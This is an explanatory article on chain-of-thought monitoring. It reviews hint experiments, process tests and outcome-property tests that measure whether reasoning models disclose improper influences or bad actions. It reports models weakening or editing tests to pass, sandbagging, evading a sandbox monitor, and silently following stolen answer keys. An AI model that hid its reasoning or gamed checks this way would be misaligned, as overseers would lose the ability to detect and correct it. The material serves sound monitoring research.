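# Whether a model's written reasoning reveals less when its actions are bad, and what that means for monitors

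## What can a monitor learn from a model's written reasoning?

Chain-of-thought monitoring means overseeing an AI model by reading the text it writes while working on a task. Researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT), and the CoT of a single run a reasoning trace. The method is useful to the extent that models write about undesirable actions before taking them. They often do, but it is less clear whether they do so as reliably as for harmless actions. This matters because nearly all the evidence available for testing monitors comes from harmless actions.

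A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers. Developers train it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes "a long internal chain of thought" before the reply, and says that training teaches the model to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. When such a model works as an agent, it alternates between reasoning and taking actions, such as running a command or editing a file.

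A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning, its actions or both, and flags suspected bad actions. Typically one frontier model monitors another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program until its tests pass, and the action log shows that the agent edited one of the tests. The edit was proper if the test was wrong, but the agent may have weakened the test to get a pass. If the model wrote in its reasoning that the bug was too hard and that it would change the test instead, the monitor can tell that the edit was bad. The overseers can then block the action, substitute a safer one or examine the run more closely. OpenAI monitors Astra in this way whenever it is used internally with tools, and the monitoring system pages staff who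 can stop the job.

A monitor that sees only a model's actions has less information than one that also sees its reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, describes an experiment in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly defended sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape, it succeeded without triggering an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

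### The case for reading the reasoning, and its limits

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, makes the case for monitoring models' written reasoning. It argues that this reasoning is likely to be informative, partly because models need to write things down and partly because they tend to do so even when they don't need to.

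Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks because of their architecture. Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which compute each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result that emerges near the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token and reads that token back in. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory, much as paper does for a person doing long division. Korbak and colleagues argue that people can by default understand this reasoning, because models learn from human writing and go on using words in roughly the way humans do, although a model could in principle use its tokens as a private code.

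Models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it. Models that exploit a flaw in their grading, or obey instructions planted on a web page, have written such things as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". This may be partly because developers normally score only the final answer, which puts much less pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. Korbak and colleagues could not say how much of the openness in such examples comes from a need to reason in writing and how much from habit. The difference matters a great deal for safety, because a model with an incentive to hide its reasoning could break a habit but would still be bound by a limit of its architecture.

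The paper also acknowledges limits to the argument. Difficult tasks force a model to write out some of its reasoning, but not necessarily the incriminating part. An agent might plan a complicated series of file edits in writing and never mention their purpose. Some dangerous actions need hardly any reasoning. A model that can do its bad reasoning internally may leave a benign trace, so a clean trace is weak evidence of safety. Korbak and colleagues also expected the visibility of reasoning to be fragile. They named several things that could erode it, including training that rewards reasoning for how it looks and architectures that reason without words.

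Some of that erosion has since happened. AISI measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working, and expresses the difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had previously tested reached about 6. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the AISI paper behind these figures, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue as models become more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

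### Three meanings of "legible"

People who call a model's written reasoning legible may mean that a human can read it, that it states what drove the action, or that it lets a reader predict the action. Reasoning can have any one of these properties without the others. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) separates them by listing the conditions that monitoring depends on: the chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, humans must be able to read it, it must match the computation behind the answer, a monitor must catch harmful behaviour from it, and it must provide information that the actions don't.

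Readability is the easiest property to check, and models' reasoning is not always readable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a study of 14 models, found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose for the final response. Claude models' reasoning was more readable. Within a family of similarly trained models, the larger ones tended to be less readable, and harder questions produced more unreadable text. The unreadable text seemed to serve some purpose, because accuracy fell by 53% when the experimenters cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold. The study considers hidden messages, leftover tokens with no remaining function and accidents of training as possible explanations, but does not settle on one.

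In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have a language model grade each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on two scales, giving developers scores they can track. Legibility measures whether a human can follow the text in the language of the question. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. The grading instructions use the example of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. Sound reasoning in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if the question was in English. A trace containing only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because the reader has to supply the derivation.

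On difficult benchmark questions, five models averaged between 97% and almost 100% of the maximum for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage. R1 was among them and scored 99% for legibility, despite the finding that it often writes gibberish. The selection of traces may explain part of the difference. Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers, arguing that a hard question can confuse a model and spoil its reasoning for reasons unrelated to transparency. An average over whole traces also changes little when a few of them contain illegible passages.

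These scores describe how models write by default, when they have no reason to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues say that the scores do not replace tests against models that try to evade a monitor. The scores also cannot show whether written reasoning reveals less about bad actions than about harmless ones, because every graded case is a correct answer to a benchmark question.

The second property, how accurately the CoT reports what produced the answer or action, is what researchers call faithfulness. It is harder to check than readability because a reader can't tell from a fluent trace alone whether the decisive reason is missing. Davies and Bearman describe several ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may have settled on its answer early and written a justification afterwards. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words themselves describe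 something else. Or it may encode its real reasoning in word choice or word order, which an ordinary reader would not notice. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that even in school arithmetic, right answers often follow invalid written steps, more so on harder problems. Since no one can yet read a model's computation directly, researchers test faithfulness indirectly, chiefly through hint experiments, which add a cue pointing to one answer and check whether a model that follows the cue says so.

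Monitorability, the third property, matters most to a monitor. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) distinguishes it from faithfulness. Monitorability requires only that a reader can detect some property of interest from the model's output, whether or not the text reflects the cause of the decision. An agent that writes "now I'll change the expected value in the test" has given its monitor enough to act on, even if it never explains why. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) quantify the idea as the mutual information between the CoT and the output, which measures how much reading one reduces uncertainty about the other.

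A trace can get full marks from Google DeepMind's grader and still mislead a reader about the model's answer. In another of the triangle examples, the trace correctly derives the answer 5, then rejects it, invokes a non-existent "Newton's law of triangles" and ends at 2.92. If the model's final answer is still 5, the trace scores 4 on both scales, because it contains the necessary steps and they are readable. A reader asked to predict the answer from the trace would probably have said 2.92.

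How much a monitor can predict from a model's reasoning also depends on the monitor. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) gave weaker models incomplete traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how well they could finish the tasks. The traces of the highest-performing models helped the weaker models least. This is a concern when a cheaper, weaker model is used to monitor a stronger one.

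### Harmless and bad actions

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A single average can hide a lot about monitorability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent from earlier runs 1,000 times. It repairs the program in 980 runs and weakens a test to get a pass in the other 20. A reader then sorts the traces by whether they reveal which of the two the agent did.

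| Action | Trace reveals it | Trace does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (repairs the program) | 882 | 98 | 980 |
| Bad (weakens a test) | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| All runs | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Among cases in which a given influence or action occurred, the disclosure rate is the share in which the CoT reports it. Here it is 90% (882 of 980) for harmless actions and 40% (8 of 20) for bad ones. The outcome gap is the rate for harmless cases minus the rate for undesirable ones, here 50 percentage points.

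The overall disclosure rate of 89% doesn't show how often the agent discloses bad actions, because bad actions are so rare. If *p* is the share of bad actions, the overall rate is (1 − *p*) times the harmless rate plus *p* times the bad rate. With *p* at 2% and a harmless rate of 90%, the overall rate would be 88.2% if the agent never disclosed a bad action and 90.2% if it always did, a difference of only two percentage points.

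Predictive accuracy looks even better. A reader who assumes a repair whenever the trace is silent will be right about all 980 harmless runs and 8 of the bad ones, or 98.8% of runs. But guessing "repair" every time, without reading any traces, would score 98%.

Two other rates measure the monitor rather than the text. Recall is the share of bad actions that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose the monitor flags 7 of the 8 bad runs with revealing traces, and 2 of the other 12 because the edits themselves look suspicious. Its recall is 9 out of 20, or 45%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless runs, its false positive rate is 5%, and staff who review its 58 alarms will find that 9 are real. Recall can exceed the disclosure rate for bad actions when the actions themselves look suspicious, or fall below it when the monitor misses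 revealing text.

Under these definitions, the outcome gap could be positive, near zero or negative. It would be positive if pressure to look good spread from a model's answers to its reasoning and suppressed mention of misconduct more than mention of other things. It would be near zero if models left out whatever was too easy to need writing down, and bad actions were no easier than harmless ones. It could be negative if bad actions took more planning. For example, an agent may correct a typo without writing any reasoning, but write three paragraphs before overriding a permission because it has to plan a way around a rule.

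To tell whether a model reveals less or more when its actions are bad, one has to compare bad and harmless cases within the same model. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra was "less likely to include incriminating information in its CoT" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the same result would appear if Astra simply wrote less about everything. The cases also need to be similarly difficult. If the coding agent cheats mainly on bugs that it cannot fix, its bad runs are also its hardest ones, and either the cheating or the difficulty could explain a difference in disclosure between the two rows of the table.

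## How do researchers measure whether the reasoning reveals what drove an action?

Researchers create situations in which they already know part of what drove the answer, then check whether the written reasoning contains it. In an intervention test, they change the prompt and see whether the model reports the change. In a process test, they set a problem with few solution paths and look for one of those paths in the reasoning. In an outcome-property test, they define a bad outcome that they can verify without the reasoning, then ask a monitor to detect it. These names come from OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of that paper's datasets in April so that other developers could run the same tests.

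### Changing the prompt

Hint experiments are the most common kind of intervention test. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large one on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered every question without a hint. It then answered again with a hint towards a randomly chosen wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Young counted the hint as an influence only if the model changed its answer and the new answer was the hinted one. For those runs alone, a second language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The experiment yields two rates:

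influence rate = runs that switched to the hinted answer ÷ all hinted runs

faithfulness rate = influenced runs whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced runs

The faithfulness rate is how often a model discloses the influence of a planted hint. It excludes runs in which the model ignored the hint, because they had no influence to disclose. Average influence rates ranged from 20.2% to 44.6% depending on the model, and faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

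The test relies on proof by contradiction. Suppose a trace contains only chemical arguments for C and no mention of the professor. If the chemistry fully explained the answer, deleting the professor's opinion from the prompt would not change it. If the answer does change, the trace must have omitted something that affected it.

Researchers disagree about how much such an omission proves. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) distinguishes traces that describe a decision process the model did not use from traces that are "lossy, not false". Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that missing hint words do not by themselves prove a trace unfaithful. They recommend supplementing hint tests with other methods, such as corrupting the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. The dispute matters less for a monitor. If it needs to detect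 that the model used the hint, an incomplete trace can be as unhelpful as a false one.

Young made the models' output as repeatable as possible, and so treated a single switch as evidence of influence. Models in ordinary use choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Guan and colleagues therefore run each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. If *p*₁ is the share of runs that give the target answer with the hint, and *p*₀ the share without it, then

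total effect = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Suppose a hint towards answer B raises the share of B answers from 30% to 60%. The total effect is 30 percentage points. In 100 runs with the hint, 60 end in B, whereas only 30 would be expected to without it. The hint must therefore account for at least half of the B answers:

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁ = 30 ÷ 60 = 50%

The true share could be higher. If the hint also turned some runs away from B, it must have brought more than 30 others to it. Nobody can tell which of the 60 answers the hint produced, because each run happens only once, with or without the hint.

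This makes a monitor hard to score, because there is no list of correct flags to compare its flags against. OpenAI therefore scores the monitor as if its flags were correct. If the monitor flags a share *s* of the B answers as due to the hint, its sensitivity score is *s* ÷ *R*, capped at 1. In the example, a monitor that flags any 30 of the 60 gets a perfect score.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that this score is only an upper limit on what they call causal recall, the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor actually flags. They also derive a lower limit:

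(*s* + *R* − 1) ÷ *R*, or 0 if that is negative

If a monitor flags 30 of the 60 B answers, those could be exactly the 30 that would have occurred without the hint. Its causal recall could then be anything from 0 to 100%, despite the perfect score. If it flags 48, at most 30 of those would have occurred anyway, so it has flagged at least 18 of the 30 answers that the hint caused, and its causal recall is at least 60%. The upper and lower limits are equal when the model never gives the target answer without the hint, because the hint then caused every B. A good hint therefore points to an answer that the model would almost never choose by itself.

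The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. Fu and colleagues scored a small Qwen model on logic puzzles that came with a suggested answer. After one kind of training, the model's score rose by 12.45 points when they used the upper limit and fell by 6.22 points when they used the lower one. OpenAI researchers published equivalent limits in October.

### Looking for a necessary step

In a process test, researchers leave the prompt unchanged and choose a problem that is hard to solve except by a known method. For example, they might ask how many steps the Collatz procedure takes to get from 22 to 1. The procedure halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The sequence begins 22, 11, 34, 17, 52 and reaches 1 after 15 steps. A model that answers 15 has probably computed those intermediate numbers, so the monitor looks for them in the trace.

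In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built 13 tasks on this principle and used them to label 3,066 traces from 10 models as faithful or not. When they compared existing automated measures of faithfulness with these labels, most did little better than chance. The best measure for whole traces scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and performance got worse on longer traces. Researchers who follow Zaman and Srivastava's advice to go beyond hint tests should therefore first check the alternative method on traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful.

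Process tests also have limits. A model may find a valid route that the researchers did not list, and the monitor will then report a missing explanation even though the trace contains one. Researchers can't use wrong answers either, because the model may have made a mistake on a known route or never tried one. The test can therefore measure how often a monitor finds reasoning that was there, but not how often it raises a false alarm.

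A missing step may also be harmless. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips writing 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. Any monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow the trace. A more important limitation for studying the outcome gap is that a process test scores only correct answers to legitimate problems. At most, it can show how fully a model writes out its working when its actions are harmless, not whether it reveals less when they are bad.

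### Checking the outcome independently

Outcome-property tests come closest to a monitor's real job. Researchers choose a fact about the model's behaviour that they can establish from its output alone, then hide that output and ask the monitor to infer the fact from the reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) follows this procedure with 12 models and also gives the monitor some context about the task.

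In OpenAI's "impossible" coding tasks, the model must write a program that passes a set of tests, but the tests impose a length or speed limit that the designers believe no honest solution can meet. If every test passes, the designers conclude that the model cheated, perhaps by editing the tests. Bakker and Anwar collect other cases with a checkable outcome. In one, the tools needed for a coding task are unavailable, so any report that the work is finished is false. In another, the model correctly answers all ten quiz questions in its reasoning, then changes some answers before submitting.

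The score should not depend on how often the model misbehaves. In the previous section's invented example, the coding agent's monitor catches 45% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Researchers often summarise a detector with the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real. With bad actions in 2% of runs, this monitor's F1 is 0.23. With bad actions in half of all runs, it would be 0.60, because a larger share of its alarms would be real. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post on the choice of metric, explains why OpenAI instead takes the geometric mean of recall and the share of harmless cases left unflagged. For this monitor, that is √(0.45 × 0.95), or about 0.65, at either rate of bad actions.

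The outcome-property test works only if the model misbehaves. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares a variant of Google's Gemma with the standard model on OpenAI's released tests. The variant never misbehaved on the only outcome-property dataset available, so there was nothing to score. Researchers can plant as many hints as they like in hint experiments, which helps explain why these experiments dominate the literature. But a model that reports a hint, such as a professor's opinion, might not report its own cheating. Of the three designs, only the outcome-property test checks this directly.

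### What distorts the comparison

All three designs can produce a false outcome gap or hide a real one, for reasons unrelated to how openly a model reasons.

One reason is that an intervention test can use only questions on which the intervention works, and chance makes those hard to identify. If a hint has no effect on a set of questions, the model will still give the target answer more often with the hint than without it on about half of them. OpenAI originally kept every question with a positive measured effect, so it included many on which the hint had no real effect.

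One of OpenAI's tests produced a false alarm about concealment. It encourages a model to sandbag, meaning to give wrong answers deliberately, and checks whether a monitor can spot this in the model's reasoning. Late in a training run, the monitor's score appeared to fall, as if the model had begun to hide its sandbagging. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. The model had largely stopped responding to the encouragement, and many of its remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, with no sandbagging for the monitor to find.

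Guan and colleagues now split the runs for each question, using 60% to decide whether the effect is clearly larger than noise and the rest to score the monitor. If they used the same runs for both, they would select questions where chance had exaggerated the effect, and the exaggeration would carry over into the score. They don't report a result when fewer than 10% of questions qualify.

Strict filtering leaves little data. In August 2026, outside researchers ran the hint test on three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its output. Only 3–5% of the 500 items from MATH, a set of competition problems, passed the filter, as did 16–17% of the items from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The items that pass also differ from model to model, so two models that take the same test are in effect scored on different questions. The same problem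 affects comparisons between kinds of hint. Young's experiment made hints easier to compare by giving each question the same wrong target for every hint. But a claim that the answer came from a stolen key changed 3,232 answers, while a claim that the model had chosen that answer before changed only 650, so the two groups may contain very different questions.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) offer a partial remedy in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times, and compared four, six and eight passes. To keep the comparison fair, they scored only questions on which the hint had a positive effect at all three settings, meaning that the model gave the target answer more often with the hint than without it. But they ran each question only four times per condition. If a model gives the target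 answer in half its runs regardless of the hint, it will still show a positive effect 36% of the time. Requiring a positive effect at all three settings lowers that to about 5%, so the rule also removes many chance results.

The choice of judge also distorts the measurement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three automated judges on the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the model. A set of 38 text patterns for phrases such as "the professor suggested" classified 74.4% of traces as acknowledging the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to review the traces that matched no pattern raised the figure to 82.6%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case independently, classified 69.7% as acknowledging it.

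The two judges disagree mostly about traces that mention a hint without relying on it. For example, the model might note that a professor favours C, work through the chemistry and conclude C. The text patterns count that as acknowledgement. Sonnet had instructions to count it only if the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. For hints of this kind, the combined system accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, and rejected only two that Sonnet accepted. Young did not check either judge against human labels, so we can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

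The outcome gap can be positive or negative depending on the judge. With the combined system as judge, the measured disclosure rate was 97.3% for a professor's opinion and 88.4% for a stolen answer key. With Sonnet as judge, the rates were 53.9% and 79.4%. If a researcher treated the professor's opinion as the harmless case and the stolen key as the bad one, the gap would be about 9 percentage points with the first judge and about −26 with the second. Young recommends that researchers report the range across several judges, which in this case would include zero.

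Outcome-property tests don't require researchers to decide what counts as acknowledgement, but they do depend on correct labels for the outcome. The August critics rebuilt the impossible coding tasks and found that some were possible. The designers had set each length limit by reducing the length of a reference solution, assuming that the reference was already nearly as short as possible. One reference solution of 1,317 characters gave a limit of 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93. In another task, the limit was 20 characters. The model reasoned that this must be a mistake, changed the limit to 2,000 and solved the problem within it. Changing the limit breaks the rules, but the model's intention is less clear than in a plain case of cheating.

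Across 750 attempts, the model passed all the tests 72 times, and OpenAI's rule would label all 72 passes as cheats. But in the group with strict speed limits and an explicit instruction not to edit the tests, all 14 passes were honest solutions. Mislabeling honest solutions as cheats makes bad actions look less visible in the model's reasoning than they are. The reasoning behind an honest solution contains no sign of cheating, so a good monitor doesn't flag it, but the evaluation counts it as a missed cheat. If half of the supposed cheats were honest, a monitor that caught every real one would have a recall of 50%. On the tasks with length limits, the monitor's score rose by about 17 percentage points when the critics counted only hacks with no good justification.

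The last distortion comes from the choice of text. A model's reasoning and its final answer can differ greatly in what they disclose. In *Lie to Me*, Young searched both for keywords connected with the hint. Averaged across the 12 models, the reasoning contained one in about 87.5% of influenced cases and the final answer in about 28.6%. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, at 93% for its reasoning and zero for its answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, breaks down a slightly larger set of 10,506 cases:

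| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Young interprets the gap in *Lie to Me* as models suppressing in their answers what they recognised in their reasoning. The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The prompt asked for one of four options, and there is no particular need to mention a professor when simply giving one. Some of the keywords, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", could also appear in a long trace for unrelated reasons, which would inflate the figure for reasoning.

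Whatever the cause, a monitor restricted to final answers would miss most of these influences, and some kinds more than others. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 62.7% of cases with a stolen answer key, against 38.7% of cases with a professor's opinion. A test based only on final answers would therefore make the influence of the stolen key look more hidden than it was.

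Some developers do not release their models' raw reasoning. Outsiders may see only a summary, and if it omits a hint, they can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out. Researchers can instead ask the model to reason step by step in its visible reply. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares visible and hidden reasoning in six models and concludes that one cannot substitute for the other. The differences grow on harder questions and when the reasoning changes the answer. Models that know about a monitor also hide misbehaviour better in the visible reply, so tests on such replies may overstate how much hidden reasoning conceals.

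### What a fair test needs

To measure the outcome gap, researchers need harmless and bad cases that are otherwise as similar as possible. Three things in particular have to match.

Researchers need to compare tasks of matching difficulty because an agent may cheat mainly on the bugs it cannot fix. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests how far a model depends on its written reasoning by planting errors in it and checking whether the model carries them forward. As the title indicates, this dependence increases as tasks get harder.

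The hints being compared must be equally explicit, because a conspicuous hint is easier to mention. Young's hints were blunter than those in the Anthropic study he modelled his experiment on, and the hint about a stolen answer key expressly told the model to use the information. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints in 74.8% of Young's cases but 39% of Anthropic's. Young lists the wording as one likely reason for the difference, along with possible changes to the model and a more generous judge. Cornish and Rogers found in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases and helpful ones in fewer than 2%, but the same caution about explicitness applies.

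The harmless and improper hints have to influence answers equally strongly, because the scoring formula treats strong and weak hints differently. Suppose a harmless hint raises the share of B answers from 30% to 60%, an improper one raises it from 30% to 90%, and a monitor flags half of the B answers in both conditions. For the harmless hint *R* is 50%, so the monitor scores 100%. For the improper hint *R* is 67%, so it scores 75%. This looks like an outcome gap of 25 points, although the monitor flagged the same share of B answers each time. With a very weak hint, the score becomes almost meaningless. If B answers rise only from 30% to 31%, the monitor can get a perfect score by flagging one in 31 of them.

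A matched hint experiment could use one question, one target answer and two nearly identical hints. One hint would attribute the answer to a document the model has permission to read, and the other to a document it doesn't have permission to read. The researchers would choose a target the model almost never picks without a hint, and use separate runs to select questions on which both hints lead the model to pick it. They would read the raw reasoning in both conditions and apply the same judges to it. To study actions rather than answers, they could give a coding agent the same bug and the same faulty test twice, allowing it to edit the test in one version and prohibiting it from doing so in the other. They would then compare the runs in which the agent made the same edit.

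## Do models disclose improper or misleading hints less often than harmless ones?

A hint can be bad because it comes from a source the model has no right to use, such as a stolen answer key, or because it points to a wrong answer. Experiments on the source have produced outcome gaps in both directions, depending on how the researchers worded the hints and judged the traces. Experiments on correctness have had more consistent results, with models mentioning wrong hints more often than right ones, which makes the outcome gap negative. However, a model that follows a wrong hint has usually just made a mistake, whereas a model that cheats may get the result it was working towards. An improper hint that gives the right answer is closer to successful cheating, but few researchers have tested that combination.

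### Improper and innocent sources

The best-known evidence that models hide improper hints comes from a 2025 study at Anthropic by Chen and colleagues, on which Young based his experiment. According to Cornish and Rogers, the study used four kinds of neutral hint and two kinds that gave the model information it was not supposed to have. The models were less likely to report the improper hints.

Young found the opposite order in 12 open-weight models, at least when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 checked for reliance on a hint, while the combined system mostly checked for a mention of one.

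| Source of the hint | Answers changed | Disclosed (Sonnet) | Disclosed (combined system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| What the automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |

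Young expected models to disclose the metadata and grader hints least, because those hints were subtle. Under Sonnet, the two hints that involve breaking rules had the highest disclosure rates instead, and the two that exert social pressure had the lowest. Young suggests that admitting deference to an expert may conflict with a model's training to reason independently, while safety training may encourage the model to point out ethical violations.

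The combined system ranks the professor's opinion first, so there is little left for that explanation to account for. If we count the stolen key and the grader as improper sources, and the professor and the earlier answer as innocent ones, the models disclosed 78.6% of improper hints and 49.5% of innocent ones under Sonnet. That is an outcome gap (innocent minus improper) of −29 percentage points. Under the combined system, the figures are 84.8% and 90.3%, a gap of about +6.

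The metadata hint, a tag in the question that contains the answer key, is hard to classify because a model could take it for either a leak or information it is free to use. Under the combined system, the gap becomes −5 if we add this hint to the innocent ones and +10 if we add it to the improper ones. Under Sonnet, the gap stays negative either way.

By the counts in Young's comparison of judges, neither judge found any disclosure in 9.1% of the improper cases and 7.7% of the innocent ones. These figures don't depend on the dispute about what counts as relying on a hint. A monitor that needs only some mention of the hint to start an investigation would therefore have done about equally well on both kinds of case.

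Individual models can show much larger differences. With Sonnet as the judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 96.4% of the grader hints that changed its answer but only 24.2% of the professor's opinions. The combined system found disclosure in 98.9% of the same model's cases overall, which leaves almost no room for a gap between hint types.

A keyword search over the same experiment suggests that models conceal improper hints. Young found no relevant keyword in either the reasoning or the answer in about 17% of cases with a stolen key, compared with 2.4% of cases with a professor's opinion. But the search counted any mention of a professor, an expert or an authority as disclosure, while the keywords for the stolen key were "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential". A trace that cited "the answer key" without any of those words would count as nondisclosure.

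Young's hints also differ in how certain they sound. The professor only "believes" that the answer is C, while the message about the stolen key presents C as fact. A model therefore has more reason to work through the problem after seeing the professor's opinion than after accepting the answer key. This would make Sonnet more likely to dismiss a reference to the professor as a passing mention, even if the model were equally open about both hints.

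### A stricter count

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, provide a check on whether Young's order depends on a lenient or unusual judge. They tested Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on open-ended problems from 27 datasets, using only hints that gave wrong answers. They counted only problems that the model solved without a hint but got wrong by adopting the hinted answer, so the hint very likely caused the error.

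Yu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint. Because it sometimes accepted vague phrases such as "the provided information", they also applied a strict keyword rule that required a trace to name the source of the hint. They did this for the original model and several retrained versions. One version was rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting. Another also received a reward, called CRoS, when its reasoning supported the answer less well after the researchers shuffled the steps.

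| Source of the hint | Original model, Gemini as judge | Original model, strict rule | Rewarded for correct answers, strict rule | CRoS, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 49.7% | 42.8% | 39.7% | 59.0% |
| Grader's code | 12.9% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 7.0% |
| Metadata | 11.1% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% |
| User's opinion | 6.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 7.6% |

All seven versions of the model disclosed unauthorised access most often, under every counting method Yu and colleagues used. This supports the order Young found with Sonnet, and here changing the judge does not reverse it.

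This doesn't show that models are more open about improper sources in general. The grader's code is also off limits to the model, yet the original model disclosed it about as rarely as the metadata. The difference may be due to the wording. In the unauthorised-access hint, the model reads that it has broken into a system and that "it's up to you to decide whether to use this information", which is likely to prompt a comment. The grader hint is code that accepts one particular answer, with no mention of a choice or a violation.

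Models often failed to mention even the hint that claimed unauthorised access. In one problem, the model had to continue a sequence that starts with −1 and then repeats 1. Without a hint, all seven versions of the model answered 1. With a hint that claimed unauthorised access and gave the answer as 0, all seven switched to 0, but only two cited the information they had received. The other five presented 0 as the continuation of a pattern, although the original model had just written that the sequence "stabilizes at 1".

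### Evidence in the other direction

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) found that models mentioned an improper hint much less often than a harmless one. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two older models prompted to write out their reasoning. One hint attributed the answer to a professor who was a recognised authority, and the other presented it as a line of restricted data. On a set of logic problems, the models mentioned the professor in 17–47% of responses and the restricted data in 1–3%.

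These rates cover all usable responses, including those that the hint did not affect. The models mentioned the restricted data less often, but not because they used it less. When the hints were correct, GPT-4o's accuracy on the logic problems rose from 34% to 54% with the professor's hint and to 69% with the restricted data. The restricted data must therefore account for roughly 35 of its 100 answers, yet GPT-4o mentioned it only once. Even if that mention came from one of the 35, the disclosure rate would be about 3%. By the same calculation, the professor's hint changed about 19 answers. GPT-4o mentioned that hint 17 times, so it could have disclosed most of those changes.

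The difference was less consistent in mathematics. GPT-4o hardly ever mentioned either source when the hint was a plain number. On school-level problems, Gemini mentioned the professor far more often than the restricted data, but on competition problems it mentioned the professor slightly less often.

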